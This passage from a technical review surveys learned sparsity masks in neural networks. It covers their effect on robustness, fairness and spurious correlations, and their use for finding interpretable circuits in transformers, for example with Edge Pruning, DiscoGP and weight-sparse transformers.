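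In October 2026, Arnstad and colleagues tested this with a sampler called the sticky ZigZag. Unlike variational training, the sticky ZigZag does not restrict the posterior to a simpler family of distributions, and it needs no relaxed gates. It moves all the weights at constant speed and reverses a weight's direction at random times, but only while that weight is moving towards lower posterior probability. A weight that reaches zero stops there for a random time and then continues in the same direction. The average length of a stop is

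(1 − π)/(π × p(0))

where π is the prior inclusion probability and p(0) is the slab's density at zero. With a slab of N(0, 1), a stop lasts 22.6 time units on average if π is 0.1 and 2.5 if π is 0.5.

In the long run, the samples follow the exact posterior, including any dependence between gates, as long as the numerical bounds used to time the reversals hold. In practice, each run starts from a trained network and explores only the region near it, so it is unlikely to visit several arrangements of the hidden units. On four regression datasets, the sampler predicted more accurately than Hubin and Storvik's variational method with the same type of prior. On Boston house prices, for example, the sampler's typical error was 3.07, compared with 3.27 for the variational method, and both networks were 86% sparse.

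Arnstad and colleagues tested a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units on digit images with added random noise. The sticky sampler set 98% of the weights to zero. Only 5% of the weights from blank pixels were non-zero, compared with all of them in the dense version. This cuts the variance of the noise passed on from those pixels by a factor of about 20. The sparse network was clearly more robust to noise than the dense one and slightly more accurate on clean images (98.0% against 97.6%).

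However, an ordinary network trained by gradient descent was more robust than either, so sparsity only partly removed the weakness that dense Bayesian sampling had introduced. On the convolutional network LeNet-5, the sparse and dense versions were about equally robust. This fits the blank-pixel explanation, because no weight in a convolutional filter is applied only to blank pixels.

The evidence is preliminary. Each result comes from a single run with small batches of data, and the researchers didn't expect the runs to have converged. The sparse sampler also started from an already pruned network, which may have contributed to its advantage. The test didn't include dropout or variational gates.

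Magnitude pruning made noise more harmful in a larger image classifier. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned ResNet-50 to 90% sparsity and compared its accuracy with the full network's. The pruned network's accuracy was about 5% lower in relative terms on clean photographs, but 40% lower on photographs with shot noise, the graininess of pictures taken in low light. Photographs rarely have permanently blank regions, so pruning may have removed connections that helped average out noise instead of useless ones.

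### Adversarial attacks

An attacker who can change each input by up to ε can change a unit's sum by up to ε times the total absolute size of its weights. For the earlier unit with weights (0.5, −1, 0.2), the maximum change is 1.7ε. Removing the second connection lowers it to 0.7ε. But retraining can enlarge the remaining weights. Resisting attacks also tends to require a larger network, because the network has to correctly classify the original image and every altered version the attacker can make.

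The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it. Researchers first combined it with magnitude pruning. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead trained the mask on these altered images. The method freezes the weights of an adversarially trained network, learns a score for every connection with a straight-through gradient, and keeps the connections with the highest scores. It then fine-tunes the remaining weights with adversarial training.

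The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for VGG16, a convolutional classifier. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images and then on attacked ones.

| Sparsity | Magnitude pruning | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.7%, 51.9% | 82.7%, 51.9% |
| 90% | 78.8%, 47.7% | 80.5%, 49.5% |
| 95% | 76.7%, 45.2% | 78.9%, 48.7% |
| 99% | 63.2%, 34.1% | 73.2%, 41.7% |

Training the mask on attacked images limits the damage from pruning, but pruning still usually reduced robustness in these tests. One exception was a wide residual network for photographs of house numbers, whose accuracy under attack rose from 60.1% to 62.8% at 90% sparsity. HYDRA sets the starting scores in proportion to the weights. When they were random instead, it did worse than magnitude pruning at 90% sparsity.

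Sehwag and colleagues also looked for a robust subnetwork inside a network trained only on clean images. The full network classified none of the attacked images correctly. A mask trained on attacked images removed half of the connections and raised accuracy on such images to 43.5%, without changing any weights. The same network can therefore contain subnetworks with very different properties, and the loss used to train the mask determines which one the mask selects.

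A small change in scores can alter the ranking enough to swap many connections in or out of the mask. The more recent *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this instability by shifting the scores in the direction that most increases the loss, then updating them to reduce the loss at that point. The paper adds this step to HYDRA and to HARP, which also learns how much to prune each layer. With HARP at 99% sparsity, the step raised VGG16's accuracy under attack from 24.2% to 36.4% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the gain was only from 41.4% to 42.0%, so fine-tuning can make up for most of the weakness of a poor mask.

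The new step did not always help, although Piras and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. On images of house numbers, it lowered a HYDRA-pruned wide residual network's accuracy under attack from 44.0% to 38.9% at 95% sparsity. On ImageNet, a harder task, the accuracy under attack of a ResNet-50 pruned with HARP and the new step still fell from 34.6% at 80% sparsity to 15.8% at 99%.

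Masks trained for other purposes sometimes also appear to make networks more resistant to attack. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), which trains probabilistic masks for shifted data, reports that its 80%-sparse networks beat dense ones at nearly every attack strength on two datasets. The dense networks used ordinary training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. The paper's two attacks also both follow the network's gradient, so they can fail because the gradient is uninformative rather than because the network is robust. Sehwag and colleagues note that some earlier pruning defences failed once attackers adapted to them.

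Earlier evidence on pruning without a robust mask is mixed. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) cites lottery tickets up to about 96% sparse that beat the original network under attack. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, cite both improvements and substantial losses, and suggest that the pruning method and the type of training explain the disagreement. In their own small, adversarially trained digit classifier, magnitude pruning to 80% sparsity lowered accuracy under a strong attack only slightly, from 91.2% to 89.6%.

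### Shifted data and uneven losses

Sparsity might help with shifted data by removing connections that fit chance patterns in the training set. It might also hurt, because pruning favours common cases. Suppose one connection improves the log-likelihood by 0.5 nats on each of five rare images, a gain of 2.5 nats. Another improves it by only 0.001 nats on each of 60,000 images, a gain of 60 nats. If the penalty for keeping a connection is 4.5 nats, as in the earlier example, minimising the objective keeps the second connection and removes the first, which is important for the rare images.

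Hooker and colleagues measured such uneven losses in networks pruned by magnitude, training 30 networks at each sparsity level. They counted the ImageNet classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average.

| Sparsity | Accuracy | Classes affected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

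At the 5% significance threshold, chance alone would make about 50 classes appear affected, so the result is weak at 30% sparsity but not at higher sparsity. Some classes improved relative to the average, but the losses were larger than the gains. On CIFAR-10, pruning to 90% sparsity affected two of the ten classes.

At 90% sparsity, the full and pruned networks usually gave different answers on about 10% of ImageNet test images. Even the full network classified only 40% of a sample of these images correctly. When 85 people examined such images, they judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of them, compared with 9% of other images. Part of the measured drop in accuracy therefore comes from images whose correct label is doubtful.

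Average accuracy can also hide harm to some groups of people. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) found that the lightest pruning of speech recognition models slightly reduced the average error rate, but raised it by 0.9 percentage points for Black speakers, who already had the worst results. The error rate for Native American speakers fell by 2.5 points.

The training method can reduce some of these losses. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) states that accuracy on corrupted images can fall substantially at high sparsity. *SAFE* (2025) trains sparse networks towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. These networks did better on corrupted and attacked CIFAR-10 images than networks pruned with ADMM, another optimisation method.

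### Misleading correlations

Pruning could remove a misleading input, but a sparsity penalty can also favour keeping it. Suppose a photograph's background predicts the type of bird with 95% accuracy through one connection, while the bird's shape gives 97% accuracy but needs 20 connections. If the predictions are well calibrated, using shape instead of background raises the log-likelihood by about 0.064 nats per image, or 64 nats over 1,000 images. At 4.5 nats per connection, the penalty for the 19 extra connections is about 86 nats, so the objective favours the background. With 2,000 images, the gain is about 128 nats and the objective favours shape.

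Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, train a mask to avoid such shortcuts without being told what they are. Their method, PruSC, starts from an ordinary trained network:

1. Group the training images into eight clusters by their activity in the last hidden layer. Images with the same misleading feature tend to fall into the same cluster.
2. Choose a small set of images, balanced between the classes. Include all images from clusters in which another class dominates, because these probably lack the usual misleading feature.
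3. Freeze the weights and train a gate for each one. The loss combines classification error, a sparsity penalty and a contrastive term. The contrastive term makes activity more similar for images of the same class in different clusters, and less similar for images in the same cluster.
4. Remove about half of the weights and fine-tune the rest on the balanced images.

The researchers measured each method's accuracy on its worst group, where a group is a combination of class and misleading feature. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. The ISIC task is to recognise skin cancer, and coloured patches appear only in images of benign cases. Waterbirds images show birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match their type. The table includes DFR, which retrains the last layer using labels for the misleading feature.

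| Dataset | Ordinary training | PruSC | DFR, with feature labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 49.7% | 89.7% | 88.3% |
| ISIC | 34.4% | 75.1% | 77.7% |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 82.5% | 91.5% |

PruSC changed average accuracy by at most about two percentage points. It did best among the methods that used no feature labels, although DFR was clearly better on Waterbirds.

Tests on CelebA with a smaller network separate the effect of the mask from that of fine-tuning:

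| Mask trained for | Fine-tuning on balanced images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | Yes | 78.9% |
| Accuracy and sparsity | Yes | 41.8% |
| Accuracy, sparsity and the contrastive term | No | 43.7% |
| Accuracy, sparsity and the contrastive term | Yes | 89.6% |

Fine-tuning worked much better with no mask than with one trained only for accuracy and sparsity. Le and colleagues conclude that even a heavily biased network contains a smaller part that relies on the right features. The evidence for this is incomplete, because their own mask did not raise worst-group accuracy by itself, although it made the network much easier to correct by fine-tuning.

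### Lost units and connections

Dropout trains a network to work with missing units, while a sparsity penalty discourages redundancy, as in the earlier example of two identical inputs. Suppose a unit's signal comes from either 100 equal connections or four, and each connection has a 10% chance of failing. The unit loses 10% of its signal on average in both cases, but the standard deviation of the loss is 3% with 100 connections and 15% with four.

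Learned gates prepare a network for lost connections only until the gates settle near 0 or 1. Protection also seems to depend on how closely training matches use. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) found that training with noise best protected networks on analog chips, whose calculations are noisy, but only if the training noise resembled the noise in use. Dropout on whole units may therefore protect less against scattered failures of single weights.

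Dangarikar and Merkel tested such failures by setting random weights to zero in their adversarially trained digit classifiers. With 40% of the remaining weights disabled, average accuracy was 70% in the unpruned network, 94% in the network pruned to 40% sparsity and 72% in the one pruned to 80%. The standard deviation over five runs was as high as 31 percentage points, so these figures are too variable to tell which network tolerates failures best. With 80% disabled, every network's accuracy was close to chance.

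Adversarial training had a clearer effect. It made networks more resistant to attack, but they began to lose accuracy at lower rates of connection failure than ordinary networks did.

A dense network is not necessarily redundant either. In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026) removed connections from fully connected recurrent networks trained on eight cognitive tasks. Random removal brought performance close to chance even when few connections were removed. Their method keeps each connection with a probability that depends on its strength and on the activity of the two units it joins. It then divides the weight of each kept connection by that probability, so the weight's expected value stays the same. With 80% of the connections gone, the networks retained part of their performance. The rescaling was essential,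 but it doesn't happen when hardware fails unexpectedly.

Even sparse networks can have more connections than they need. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) found that removing connections at random gradually reduced accuracy, which reached its minimum when about 80% were removed. Removing the weakest connections first reduced accuracy only slightly up to about the same point.

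None of these experiments compares dropout with learned gates, so the argument about redundancy remains untested. A direct test would train the same network with dropout, with learned gates and with magnitude pruning, then disable the same share of connections at random in each trained version. It would need to try many failure patterns on each version, because Dangarikar and Merkel's results varied so much between patterns.

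## Learned masks as a tool for interpreting trained networks

Researchers also use gates to find circuits in a trained network. They freeze its weights and train only the gates on one behaviour. The connections whose gates stay open are the proposed circuit for that behaviour. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full network's behaviour after researchers ablate, or switch off, everything outside it.

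### The frozen-network procedure

1. Take a trained network and freeze its weights.
2. Choose one behaviour and collect examples that isolate it, such as sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject.
3. Put a gate on every weight, unit or edge, and start with most gates open.
4. Decide what value replaces a part whose gate is closed.
5. Train the gates to minimise the error on the examples plus a penalty for each open gate. The error can be the distance from the correct answers or from the full network's own outputs.
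6. Turn the gates into a fixed mask, often with a threshold of 0.5, and test the subnetwork on new examples.
7. Invert the mask, so that only the rest of the network remains, and test that too. If the rest still performs the behaviour, the subnetwork is sufficient but not necessary.
8. Study the surviving parts.

Step 4 matters more than it may seem. Suppose a component outputs 5.2 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 4.8 when it is plural. On a singular sentence, the three usual replacements have different effects:

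| Replacement | Value passed on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removes the signal and the constant 5, which later layers may need |
| Average over many inputs | 5.0 | Removes only the signal |
| Value from a contrasting input | 4.8 | Replaces the signal with the one for a plural subject |

A contrasting input is a copy of the example with one relevant detail changed. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) warns that changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

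### Separate functions without reuse

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) tested whether frozen networks use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights when they need one function twice, as a modular network should. They gave each weight a Bernoulli gate that started with a 90% chance of being open, and trained the gates with a straight-through gradient. The gates had to be binary because fractional gates could rescale the weights and change the function under study.

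In one experiment, networks learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, with an extra input specifying the operation. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. With only the addition mask in place, a feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. The networks had therefore specialised to some extent.

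In another experiment, the network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. The researchers presented one pair at a time, so one set of weights for addition could have served both. The table gives the accuracy of a feedforward network:

| Weights kept | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Mask for pair 1 | 100% | 1% |
| Everything except the mask for pair 1 | 20% | 94% |

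Guessing gives 1% accuracy, since there are 100 possible answers. Removing the weights for pair 1 hardly affected accuracy on pair 2, so the network had learned addition twice. The result was even clearer in a recurrent network, which scored 2% on pair 1 and 100% on pair 2 after the same removal.

Csordás and colleagues found a similar lack of reuse in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. They trained a network on all kinds of commands, then trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. In a recurrent network, this mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action, and the remaining subnetwork did badly on commands that combined "jump" with other words. They conclude that the network had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of a general rule. The sparsity penalty makes this conclusion less certain, because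 it encourages the removal of any weight that isn't needed for the examples used to train the mask.

Image classifiers also had weights specific to a single class. Training a mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes sharply reduced accuracy on the missing class but only slightly reduced it on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

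### Subnetworks as probes

To test whether a language model has learned some part of grammar, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. A powerful probe can learn the task by itself, so its accuracy may reveal little about the model. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) removes weights instead of adding layers. Its probe is a subnetwork of BERT, an early language model, which they chose with hard concrete gates while training an output layer for the task.

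Their main version has one gate per unit, or about 55,000 binary choices. The standard probe they compared it with has one hidden layer and about 1.2 million adjustable weights. They also ran both probes on a copy of BERT with random weights, where a good probe should do badly. The table gives accuracy, or the usual equivalent score for the task:

| Task | Trained BERT, subnetwork | Trained BERT, standard | Random BERT, subnetwork | Random BERT, standard |
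|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 90.3 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Sentence structure | 86.9 | 76.7 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
| Names of people and places | 87.9 | 84.8 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

The subnetwork probe was better at finding what the trained model had learned on all three tasks. Cao and colleagues say that it is also less able to learn a task by itself, but the results support this clearly only for names. On parts of speech, it scored slightly higher than the standard probe on the random model. When the researchers kept BERT's trained word embeddings and randomised the rest, the two probes scored within about 1.3 points of each other on every task.

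The surviving weights also showed where BERT handles each task. Those for identifying parts of speech were in the lowest layers, those for sentence structure were higher, and those for names were higher still. In models with randomised layers, the surviving weights were spread evenly across the layers. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) later used the same kind of probe.

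Random networks are an important control because choosing a mask is itself a form of learning. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, trained masks on two speech models to tell 15 vowels apart:

| Network | HuBERT | Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Full trained model with a trained output layer | 79.8% | 55.3% |
| Mask on the trained model | 89.2% | 85.6% |
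| Mask on a random model with a random output layer | 77.3% | 74.3% |

On Wav2Vec 2.0, a mask over random weights beat the full trained model by 19 percentage points, so a subnetwork's accuracy alone is not evidence that masks recover computation learned in training. Wei and colleagues argue that the remaining gap between trained and random models shows that they do, and the gap does support this claim.

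### Subroutines inside a task

Lepori and colleagues took a network trained only on a whole task and looked inside it for the parts of that task. Each example has four images. In three, one shape is inside another and touches it. The network must pick out the fourth image, which breaks this rule.

A network could solve this with separate parts for "inside" and "touching" or with a single template for the combination. If the parts are separate, a mask trained for "inside" should find odd images that fail on "inside" but not those that fail on "touching". With that subnetwork removed, the rest of the network should find those that fail on "touching" but not those that fail on "inside". The researchers trained the networks without dropout, which would have taught them to tolerate missing units and so weakened this test. They trained the masks with continuous sparsification, so the gates were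 not random.

Image classifiers and a small version of BERT showed the expected pattern for most rules. When a rule combined the number of shapes with whether they touched, touching depended on a small separable subnetwork, while number was spread more widely. Three results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those of randomly initialised networks. Pretraining made the subnetworks more consistently separable in BERT but not in the image classifiers.

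These findings are compatible with the lack of reuse that Csordás and colleagues observed, because a network can keep its functions in separate parts and still fail to reuse a part in a new context. The method requires researchers to name the subroutines in advance, so they cannot use it to discover ones they have not thought of.

### Gates on edges between components

Gates on weights can remove most of a network's weights and still leave its overall wiring almost unchanged. For one task, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, kept only 1.9% of the weights of the language model GPT-2 small. About 94% of the model's components still had some of their weights, and every edge between components remained.

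A transformer's components are mainly attention heads and feed-forward layers. They communicate through the residual stream, a running sum to which each component adds its output. Each component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so an edge from one component to another is a single term in that sum. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put a gate z on each term:

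term = z × (output on the real input) + (1 − z) × (output on the contrasting input)

The gates follow the hard concrete distribution, and training minimises the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. The sparsity target rises during training. High sparsity was hard to reach with gates on edges alone, so the researchers also gave each component a gate that closes all its outgoing edges at once.

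The table compares Edge Pruning with two other methods, ACDC and EAP, on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Anna". ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. EAP estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. All the circuits in the table have 96.6% of the edges removed.

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
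|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning found a useful circuit at this sparsity. The methods' results were closer on simpler tasks. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs. This is valuable evidence because nobody knows the correct circuit for ordinary networks.

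Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "not False and True". When the prompt contained instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the full model. When the prompt contained worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.3%, compared with 89.3% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

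The circuits matched the full model's accuracy more closely than its individual answers, which they reproduced only 90% and 91% of the time. They were therefore right in some cases where the full model was wrong, which offset some of the circuits' errors. The search used 32 high-end GPUs, and the researchers interpreted only a small region of the result.

### Penalising a complement that still works

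DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, puts Bernoulli gates on weights and edges together and replaces closed parts with zero. Its loss has three terms:

- The circuit should give the same answers as the full network.
- The complement, meaning everything outside the circuit, should give every possible answer the same probability.
- Few gates should be open.

The loss term for the complement addresses redundancy. If a network has two copies of a mechanism, a circuit containing only one can perform the task perfectly. The complement, which contains the other copy, still gives the right answers, so training has to bring both copies into the circuit.

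On the task of choosing between two names, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-2 small had these results:

| Method | Weights kept | Edges kept | Circuit accuracy | Complement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight gates only | 1.9% | 100% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| ACDC | 100% | 2.5% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 100% | 3.0% | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, weights and edges | 1.8% | 2.0% | 100% | 49.2% |

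The joint method gave the smallest circuit without losing accuracy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the complement term, since it does not include a version of DiscoGP without that term.

ACDC's poor result also depends on the test, which replaces removed edges with zeros, whereas ACDC chooses edges using contrasting inputs. Yu and colleagues defend zeros as the stricter choice. On this task, they found that an edge's signals for real and contrasting inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the signals point in the same direction. An edge "removed" by substituting the signal from a contrasting input therefore still carries nearly all of its original signal.

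A contrasting input is very similar to the original partly by design, because it should differ only in the detail under study. Critics of using zeros object that they put the network in a state it never encounters in normal use. Using zeros tests whether a circuit can work alone, while using contrasting inputs tests whether it accounts for the difference between two inputs.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that methods which optimise the choice of edges tend to outperform heuristic ones. Optimisation methods are still a minority, though. Only one of the 13 discovery methods in the toolkit by Seth and colleagues trains a mask.

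### Weight-sparse transformers

In a dense network, one unit often takes part in many unrelated computations, so even a small circuit can be hard to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this by making transformers sparse during training. They trained the models on Python code and left as few as 1 in 1,000 weights non-zero.

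After each training update, the method set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, without using gates. The share of weights kept started at 100% and typically fell to its target over the first half of training. This is gradual magnitude pruning, repeated at every step. A zeroed weight could return after a later update. The researchers also tried hard concrete gates, which gave a slightly higher loss at every sparsity. With a strong penalty, those gates tended to close completely, so the researchers had to limit it.

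They then froze the network and trained a mask for each of 20 simple tasks. Each task is to choose between two continuations of a piece of code, such as a single or double quotation mark at the end of a string. The gates act on nodes. A node is a unit, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a single non-zero weight between two nodes.

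As in BinMask, each gate is either on or off, with no random sampling, and is trained with a version of the straight-through gradient. Turning a gate off fixes its node at its average activation over the training text. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same overall loss on code. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

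Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how edges are counted. The masks remove nodes, and the count includes every non-zero weight between the nodes that remain. If ten units in a dense network each read the same ten channels, they have 100 edges, whether or not all of them matter. Masks on individual edges might therefore shrink the dense circuits further. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal, but that they pruned nodes because it was computationally simpler.

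### The circuit that closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. The first feed-forward layer reads the opening quotation mark. One unit, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of mark. Another, the type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the type classifier as its value. The key at each position, multiplied by the head's query, determines how much attention that position receives. The value is what the head copies from there.
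3. At the end of the string, the query is a constant positive number, so the head attends mainly to the opening mark.
4. The head copies the type classifier's value to the end of the string. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

Suppose, for example, that the query is 4, and the key is 2 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other positions. The attention score is then 8 at the opening mark and 0 at each of the others, so the opening mark receives e⁸/(e⁸ + 9), or about 99.7%, of the attention.

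The main components of this circuit are the two units, the channel that compares queries with keys, and the value channel. They have 41 edges in the whole network, and this task uses 9 of them. Because there are so few connections, the researchers hope people could understand such a circuit without first choosing a task.

### Testing an explanation by its predictions

The circuit for closing nested lists allowed a more demanding test. The model must predict whether a list closes with one bracket or two. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

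Suppose each open bracket contributes 1 and the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, so the circuit correctly detects a nested list. Among 40 tokens they average only 0.05, so the circuit should misclassify the list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit, and the full sparse model did make it on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than a faithfulness score, because they correctly predicted an error on inputs that had played no part in finding the circuit.

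The researchers examined only three circuits by hand and chose them because they looked simple. Each took about a day of work, including manually removing leftover nodes. They only partly explained the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. They acknowledge that replacing removed nodes with their averages is a weaker test than replacing them with values from random text.

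### Costs and the limit on scale

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. GPUs process scattered zeros inefficiently, and many units become inactive during training. Finding the circuits takes further computation, since the researchers ran 256 mask-training jobs for each combination of model and task to tune the settings.

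Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but reduces its ability. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both. The researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They expect that sparse models will never match the efficiency of dense ones, so the method cannot produce a readable version of a leading model from scratch. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, describes the same limits on scale and computation.

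One way around the problem is to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with small translation layers called bridges between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The researchers call these results preliminary.

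### Explaining single weights

A circuit describes what a weight does for one task, but it may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short rule could describe when a weight matters across all of a model's usual text. They ablated one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote candidate rules for these places, such as "the word follows a verb of speaking".

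To test a rule, they ablated the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. For a good rule, this should recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply should recover at most 25%. A rule could apply to at most half of the text and had to hold up on ten new samples.

| Model | Sampled non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
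| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, general text | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the fairest because they have the same architecture. In that comparison, sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable rule about six-fold. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter had a reliable rule. Most non-zero weights in both sparse models still had none, and the sample covered only the feed-forward layers.

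### Random and deterministic gates

The methods differ in whether their gates are random during training:

| Method | What the gates control | Gates during training | Replacement for removed parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Single weights | Random, Bernoulli | Zero |
| Cao and colleagues | Single weights or groups | Random, hard concrete | Zero |
| Lepori and colleagues | Single weights | Deterministic | Zero |
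| Edge Pruning | Edges and components | Random, hard concrete | Contrasting input (mainly) |
| DiscoGP | Weights and edges | Random, Bernoulli | Zero |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Nodes, after training | Deterministic | Average |

None of these methods trains the gates with the full ELBO, so even when the gates are random, their probabilities are only used to find a mask, as with the L0 penalty. In experiments by Csordás and colleagues, the probabilities generally ended up near 0 or 1, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered.

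Gao and colleagues also tried hard concrete gates for finding circuits but could not improve on their deterministic masks. This single comparison covers one kind of model, and the networks in the other studies differ too much to tell whether random gates find better circuits.

### Sparse training compared with masks added later

Training a model to be sparse appears to make it easier to interpret than adding a mask afterwards does. Gao and colleagues used the same kind of mask on sparse and dense models, so the large difference in circuit size came from training, except for the part caused by counting every weight between the remaining nodes. The results for single weights also support this, and they do not depend on a mask or a choice of task.

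Edge counts can understate how much a mask on a dense model leaves unexplained. An edge in the string-closing circuit is a single weight, while an edge in the CodeLlama circuit joins whole components, each with many weights of its own. The CodeLlama circuit therefore contains far more to interpret than a reader would expect from its 1,041 edges.

Masks are still useful in a sparse model, where they narrowed 41 edges down to the 9 that close a string. Unlike sparse training, they can also be trained on a model that people already use. A sparse model's circuits explain a dense model only if the two work in the same way. The shared mistake on long lists and the experiments with bridges suggest that they sometimes do, but so far only for simple tasks in small models.

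## Whether the subnetwork found is essential

A trained mask shows which connections one search kept. Calling the resulting subnetwork essential can mean three different things:

- **Sufficient:** it does the task when everything else is switched off.
- **Necessary:** the full network fails when the subnetwork is switched off.
- **Unique:** no very different subnetwork would pass the same tests.

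Suppose a network chooses between two answers and contains two copies, A and B, of one mechanism, with 10 connections each. Each copy adds 3 to the log-odds of the right answer, or 0 if it is removed.

| Copies kept | Log-odds | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 99.8% |
| A only | 3 | 95.3% |
| B only | 3 | 95.3% |
| Neither | 0 | 50% |

Copy A is sufficient, since it reaches 95.3% alone. It is neither necessary nor unique, because copy B also reaches 95.3% when A is removed, and the two share no connections.

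A small change to the example shows that a circuit can be necessary without being unique. If both copies receive their input through one shared connection, copy A plus that connection is both sufficient and necessary, because removing the shared connection also disables copy B. The same is true of copy B plus the connection, yet the two circuits have only one of 21 connections in common.

The shared connection is necessary but far from sufficient by itself, and something similar holds in language models. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found that sufficient circuits were often large, but that ablating only the 20 highest-ranked edges lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models tested.

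Measuring necessity is harder when other components compensate for the one removed. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore scores the effect of removing a circuit separately from its faithfulness. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a stricter standard, completeness, which requires that ablating the circuit do as much damage as ablating every relevant component. Copy A fails this standard because removing it lowers the log-odds only to 3.

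### Different circuits for the same task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* tested uniqueness in GPT-2 small, mainly on the task of choosing between two names. It measures the overlap of two circuits as

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

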